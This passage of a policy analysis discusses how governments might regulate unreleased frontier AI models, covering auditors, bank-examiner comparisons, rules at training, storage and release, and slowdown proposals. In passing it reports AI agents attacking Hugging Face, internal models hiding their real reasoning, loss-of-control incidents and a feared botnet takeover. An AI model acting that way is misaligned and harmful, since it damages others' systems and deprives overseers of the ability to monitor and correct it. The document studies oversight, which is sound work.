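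Reuters reported the first deadlines on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until 31 December to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The auditors will therefore have a month to learn how a company works before there is an agreed minimum to judge it against. Cotra's doubts about the underlying science suggest that the first standards will be rough.

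The companies' accounts of the accord don't settle whether it covers unreleased models. Anthropic describes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes one to accept "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Neither description depends on a model being released. Many of the most important controls, such as the barriers around research clusters, exist mainly for models that the public has never used. OpenAI also counts its embedded assessments, which include unreleased models, towards its commitments.

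So the accord probably extends to models in internal use, at least indirectly. An auditor who examined how a company protects its weights would also learn something about the security of stored models. But a company could satisfy both descriptions without telling the auditor how many models it has or letting anyone test them. The standards due in January could close this gap by requiring a list of models as one of the controls. Even then, the promise would remain voluntary and not bind companies outside the six, such as Safe Superintelligence.

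### The comparison with bank examiners

Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators post inside the largest banks. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider can, and the public may suffer if it takes too many, so someone who represents the public should work inside it. The same reasoning applies to Anthropic, though the company admits that the comparison is imperfect.

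The main difference between bank examiners and METR's staff is legal power. American law entitles examiners of national banks to look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing an examiner is a crime. If examiners find something dangerous, their agency can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives. METR's staff can ask Anthropic for a document, but no law requires Anthropic to provide it. If METR's staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to keep running, they could tell the company and publish a warning.

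Banks also can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas METR is inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it accepts free access and computing from the companies and would lose its view of the most advanced models if a company ended the arrangement. METR's account of its spring pilot shows that the need to preserve relationships can influence even an unpaid assessor's decisions.

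Small teams are another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, because they would spend most of their time keeping up with what it produces. Large banks, by comparison, have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. METR can use AI to read more, as its researchers did at OpenAI in the summer, but they found that their AI assistants too readily accepted claims made by the agents under investigation.

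METR does have one advantage over the examiners because it can publish, which lets it put pressure on Anthropic through customers, investors and lawmakers. Bank examination reports are confidential, so customers may find out about a problem only when the bank fails. Examiners also may not use their legal powers in time. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 open findings against it, and the Federal Reserve's own review criticised them for not forcing the bank to fix its problems sooner.

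Some public authorities can already compel AI companies to provide information. The European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it and can fine a provider that refuses, though a company could dispute whether this applies to a model it has never placed on the market. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, and a court can order a defendant to hand over internal records. Neither power places assessors inside a laboratory day to day. The SAFE AI bill proposes resident government evaluators, which would come closer to the banking model.

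## Should rules apply to training, storage or release?

A regulator could act before a developer trains a model, before its staff start to use the model, while the model is in storage, or when the developer wants to release it. American policy has mostly favoured acting at release. AI Central's *Free to Build* compares a White House order, a draft law in Congress and a new Colorado law, all from May and June 2026, and finds that each regulates how companies release or use AI but leaves them largely free to build it.

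The table shows which harms a rule at each point could prevent if the developer obeyed it.

| Harm | Before training | Before internal use | During storage | At release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the weights | Yes | No | Partly, through better security | No |
| Misuse by insiders | Yes | Partly | Partly, by locking the file away | No |
| Harmful action by the model | Yes | Partly, but not during training or tests | An idle model takes no action | Only after release |
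| Undisclosed speeding-up of research | Yes | Yes | Partly, by revealing that the model exists | No |
| Sudden release | Yes | Partly, by warning officials | Partly, by warning officials | Yes |
| Misuse by the public | Yes | No | No | Yes |

A rule that stops a model from being trained prevents all of its harms, which is the only reason this stage looks like the best one to regulate. The rule also prevents all of the model's benefits, and regulators know least about a model before it is trained.

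### Before training

Just Security suggests that governments license training runs above a set amount of computing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes a law with five principles, the first being that companies should assess a model's risks before they build or use it as well as before they sell it. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, companies would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they began to train a new frontier model, and regulators could block a run that posed an unacceptable risk.

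If rules applied to training, the regulator would need to see the developer's chips, its plan for the run and its security. The model would not exist yet, so the regulator would have to rely on forecasts from earlier and smaller models instead of tests. It would sometimes stop a harmless run or approve a dangerous one.

A developer could avoid a licence by keeping each run below the threshold, distilling a new model, or doing more reinforcement learning on one it already had. Amodei prefers thresholds based on capability, which would close some of these gaps, but the regulator could not apply them with confidence until training had begun.

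### Before internal use

Under Amodei's plan, a new frontier model would need a second assessment when staff began to use it, and the regulator could forbid that use. If the model were much more capable, there would also be a wait of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use it to improve the next frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend that wait. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement, and to give people time to study each new model first. Safety work could go ahead during the wait.

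Anthropic is trying a 14-day version of this wait on itself. To enforce one, a regulator would have to know when training ended and what jobs the model was doing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical essay by a software developer, objects that Anthropic decides what counts as safety work, and that Amodei doesn't mention anyone who checks the 14 days or publishes a log.

That line is hard to draw even for an honest company, because training a model to follow instructions more closely makes it both safer and more useful. A less honest company could keep adding a little training so that the model was never finished and the wait never began. It could also make a series of small improvements, none large enough to count as "much more capable". Evaluators with access to the company's job records could catch the cruder attempts.

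The wait would itself produce a small stockpile. Anthropic finished three notable internal models between July and October 2026, about one every six weeks. With a 60-to-90-day wait for each, the company would usually have had one or two models it could use for safety work but not to improve their successors.

### During storage

None of Amodei's five principles deals specifically with a model in storage. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the fifth would let the authorities stop a company from training or deploying a model whose safety and security fell short of its abilities. A company that left a powerful model idle on a badly protected drive would not be training or deploying it.

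A law capping the number of models a developer may keep would hardly reduce the danger, because a company allowed ten models would delete its failed experiments and keep the ten best. The company could also argue that several versions were one model.

A time limit, such as a requirement to release or delete every model within a year, would have a different fault. Competitors would probably have caught up with most models by then, so the rule would come too late to prevent much harm. In the few cases where a model was still unusually dangerous, the developer might feel pressure to sell it, or might destroy evidence that investigators needed. Letting the developer lock the model away offline instead would remove most of that pressure.

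With compulsory declaration, officials know what to inspect and whose security to check, though declaration does not make a model safer by itself. It also burdens developers much less than a cap or a deadline. A company could still leave a model off the list, and because a model file is so easy to hide, officials would depend on chip records and employees willing to talk.

### At release

Rules are easiest to enforce at release because the public can see it happen. The regulator needs the finished model and people able to test it. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the American think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues for compulsory review before any frontier model reaches the public. He considers the $15 million budget of CAISI, the US government's testing body, far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year.

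In April 2026, Just Security argued that a power to pause releases has the advantage of leaving training and testing alone. Three months later, the attack on Hugging Face came out of a test. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* asked for government power to block a model's deployment, with penalties tied to global revenue. By November, Amodei wanted officials to be able to step in earlier, by blocking training and internal use too.

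A developer can avoid a release rule by not releasing the model, and still profit by selling what the model produces. For example, a company could use a private model to design drugs and sell only the drugs.

### Do release rules enlarge the stockpile?

Strict rules that apply only to release could lead companies to keep more models in-house. Suppose a model would save its developer $500 million in research costs whether or not it went on sale, and would earn another $300 million from customers before a successor replaced it. The company would sell the model if testing and safeguards for release cost $100 million, but if new rules raised that cost to $350 million, it would keep the model to itself and still save the $500 million.

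Delay can have the same effect. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a new model leads the market for three months, a 30-day review takes up a third of that time and a 90-day review takes up all of it, so the developer might skip the release and sell the next model instead. AI Central reports that the June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary government access up to 30 days before wider release. It also reports that the White House shelved an earlier draft with 90-day reviews after lobbying by Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

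The usual reply is that companies need the revenue, since lower research costs don't pay for chips and investors want to see customers. Events in the autumn of 2026 give this reply some support. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei first called for a slowdown, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's essay, counts four Gemini 4 models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November.

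Some evidence supports the other side. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back from February to June, so the company was willing to give up sales. At the end of November it was again holding some newer models back from general release, this time until its classifiers got better at catching misuse. That hold does not stop staff from using the models.

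None of these cases tests the argument directly, because Anthropic held its models back by choice and no American law made release burdensome. The closest test is the export-control order of 12 June, which suspended access to Fable 5 worldwide. Anthropic kept releasing models after the government lifted the order, so one abrupt intervention did not persuade it to keep its best models private. A permanent rule covering every release could have a larger effect.

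Developers will probably sell most general-purpose models in some form because of the revenue. A costly release rule would be more likely to discourage them from selling specialised models with few likely customers and models that a better one will soon replace. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive to keep models in-house by requiring the main assessment before internal use. A developer would then have paid for most of the testing before deciding whether to sell the model, so withholding it would save little.

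### Gradual release or withholding

Supporters of gradual release want people to get each improvement as it comes, perhaps with trusted groups first, instead of several at once after a long wait. Schools, courts and banks can then adjust gradually, and developers can find faults while the models are still fairly weak. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* argues that the future is safer if power is widely distributed, whereas a withheld model serves only its owner and whomever the owner chooses.

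Early releases teach developers less if the next model is very different, and OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* cautions that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive. Selling access only partly distributes power, because the company keeps the weights, chooses which requests to block and can cut customers off. Publishing the weights would end that control, but it would also let criminals remove the model's safeguards.

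The best-known complaint that restrictions on models hinder defenders followed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The company's staff first used leading commercial models to analyse the records of the break-in. Their requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' filters, which could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, blocked them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights, on its own machines. OpenAI's agents had been working without such filters. In *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) finds this imbalance infuriating and thinks that restrictions meant to make people safer may be making them less safe.

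The complaint is fair, but it concerns filters more than unreleased models. The models that blocked Hugging Face's requests for help were already on sale. If OpenAI had released its prototype, it would presumably have added similar filters, which could have blocked the company again. Hugging Face needed a lightly filtered model at short notice. Project Glasswing gives approved organizations that kind of access, but the attack took place over a weekend, and a company under attack can't wait for its application to be approved. Developers could approve likely targets in advance. Sexton's plan is similar in that it would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure the first access to new models.

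Hugging Face also studied the attack with a weaker model than the ones that carried it out. Defenders may therefore not need a model as capable as the attacker's for every task, though finding flaws before an attacker does is harder than reading records after an attack.

Withholding a model makes the most sense when attackers would benefit from it sooner than defenders. A criminal can use a newly found flaw the same day, while a hospital may take months to install the fix. A company that withholds a model can also change its mind later, which it can't do after publishing the weights. But the delay protects people only if the company warns software makers about the flaws its model finds.

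### Proposals to slow development

Several people who run or work for frontier developers now want to slow the creation of stronger models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argues for this because AI is increasingly speeding up its own development and because the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents will try. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

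Under Amodei's three-step plan, each developer would first give outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to negotiate an agreement with authoritarian ones. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, reports that those talks might include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

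Amodei does not want to halt training, and existing models are important to his plan. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous agents from them. He argues that researchers could learn a great deal from today's models with another year or two to study them. The plan would keep the stockpile, and models with known faults would become useful for research. They would need strong protection because they would still be running.

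The November essay added the five legal principles and an example from Anthropic, which had delayed the start of its next model's pre-training from November to January, mainly to protect the weights and improve alignment. According to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Amodei said that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, which makes up for some of the lost time.

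Tech Trenches objects that no outsider saw the original date or will see the run begin. But Anthropic had already disclosed a postponement of more than a month in its share prospectus, and the legal risk of a false statement there is some independent reason to believe in the delay.

The November principles would do less about existing models than about new ones. According to Diario TI, they would require assessments when a company started to train or use a new frontier model. A model already in heavy internal use when the law took effect, as Model 2 might be, could therefore go without either assessment. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a deadline for companies to assess every frontier model they were still using.

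OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a proposal on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, measured by perplexity and other tests. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before crossing a limit. OpenAI says the proposal is meant to preserve people's control over the future, and that it would rather never build superintelligence than have people lose that control.

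According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the two plans differ mainly in who decides. Amodei wants a law, while Altman and Brockman rely on an agreement between companies and give governments no specific role. They also don't specify a first limit, who would check compliance or any penalty. OpenAI argues that shared standards are necessary because a company that slows down alone can't know whether its rivals are doing the same. But if nobody checks compliance with those standards, the company would be just as uncertain.

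Altman and Brockman do not say what would happen to a model that already exceeded a limit. Its developer could be required to stop using it, lock it away, or just not train a stronger one, and these would have very different effects. They suggest that the first limit should depend on whether people can still supervise what models do. The insiders who spoke to Axios in November said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their real reasoning. If that is right, the first limit might already apply to models that the companies have.

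Some of those insiders want companies to stop training new models altogether. That would keep more capable models out of the stockpile, but the models that alarmed them would remain, and companies could make those models more effective with better tools and more computing power. The draft treaty on superintelligence has a similar weakness because it would let people keep using existing models.

A halt would also make existing models more valuable to steal. At present, a stored model loses much of its importance within months as competitors overtake it. If nobody trained anything better, the strongest private models and the companies that owned them would stay ahead for years. People who want to stop training therefore have the most reason to want a complete list of existing models and strict rules on their use.

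Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks whether he would still oppose a halt if every relevant country and company joined it. His answer would clarify whether he objects to any halt or only to a unilateral one.

### Critics of special rules

Some people doubt that unreleased models need their own rules. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers as companies, much as American law regulates banks and insurers. They argue that a model is a poor target for regulation because much of a system's ability comes from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it, and because thresholds based on measures such as training compute soon go out of date.

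This is a good argument against relying on a fixed threshold. Supervision of the whole company would also cover its stored models automatically, but the supervisor would still need to know which models the company had, as a bank supervisor needs to know about the bank's loans. Supervising only large companies would miss a small laboratory with one very capable model.

Other critics suspect the companies' motives. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* notes that Anthropic has called for brakes on a race in which it is a front-runner. Tech Trenches argues that a challenger would have to pay for the same tests, evaluators and waiting periods with a fraction of Anthropic's money. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, similarly argued that regulating laboratories that can afford large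 legal teams lets them write the rules.

Whether a rule favours established companies depends on its details. Fixed costs favour them because richer companies can absorb such costs more easily. A declaration that takes a few hundred hours of work is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford to train a frontier model, but a licence that takes months of legal argument might. The waiting period could instead favour challengers, because Amodei's law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A company further back could keep using its best model for research while the leaders waited.

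Mowshowitz worries that companies would comply only on paper. Anthropic wrote one safety document for California's law and keeps another that it treats as its real policy, and he doubts that a legal definition of a risk report could stop a company from gaming it. His concern supports simple duties, such as declaring a model and protecting its weights, which an inspector can check more easily than the quality of an argument.

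Power over release could also become too concentrated in government. Sexton cites the June order against Fable 5, which the government issued after a call from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic test. The government took no similar action against GPT-5.5, which Sexton considers about as capable, and never explained why it later lifted the order on Fable 5. Le Pogam makes the broader point that Amodei discusses controlling AI at length but never addresses how to control the officials who could switch it off.

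These worries grow if officials can also block training and internal use, because they could then stop a company's research before the public knew about it. Sexton considers licensed private auditors as a way to keep politicians at a distance, but warns that auditors paid by the companies could end up approving models without real scrutiny. He also wants any order to block a model to be temporary and, where possible, reversible. For an unreleased model, a law should also require written reasons and allow a quick appeal to a court, since no customers would notice the order and complain.
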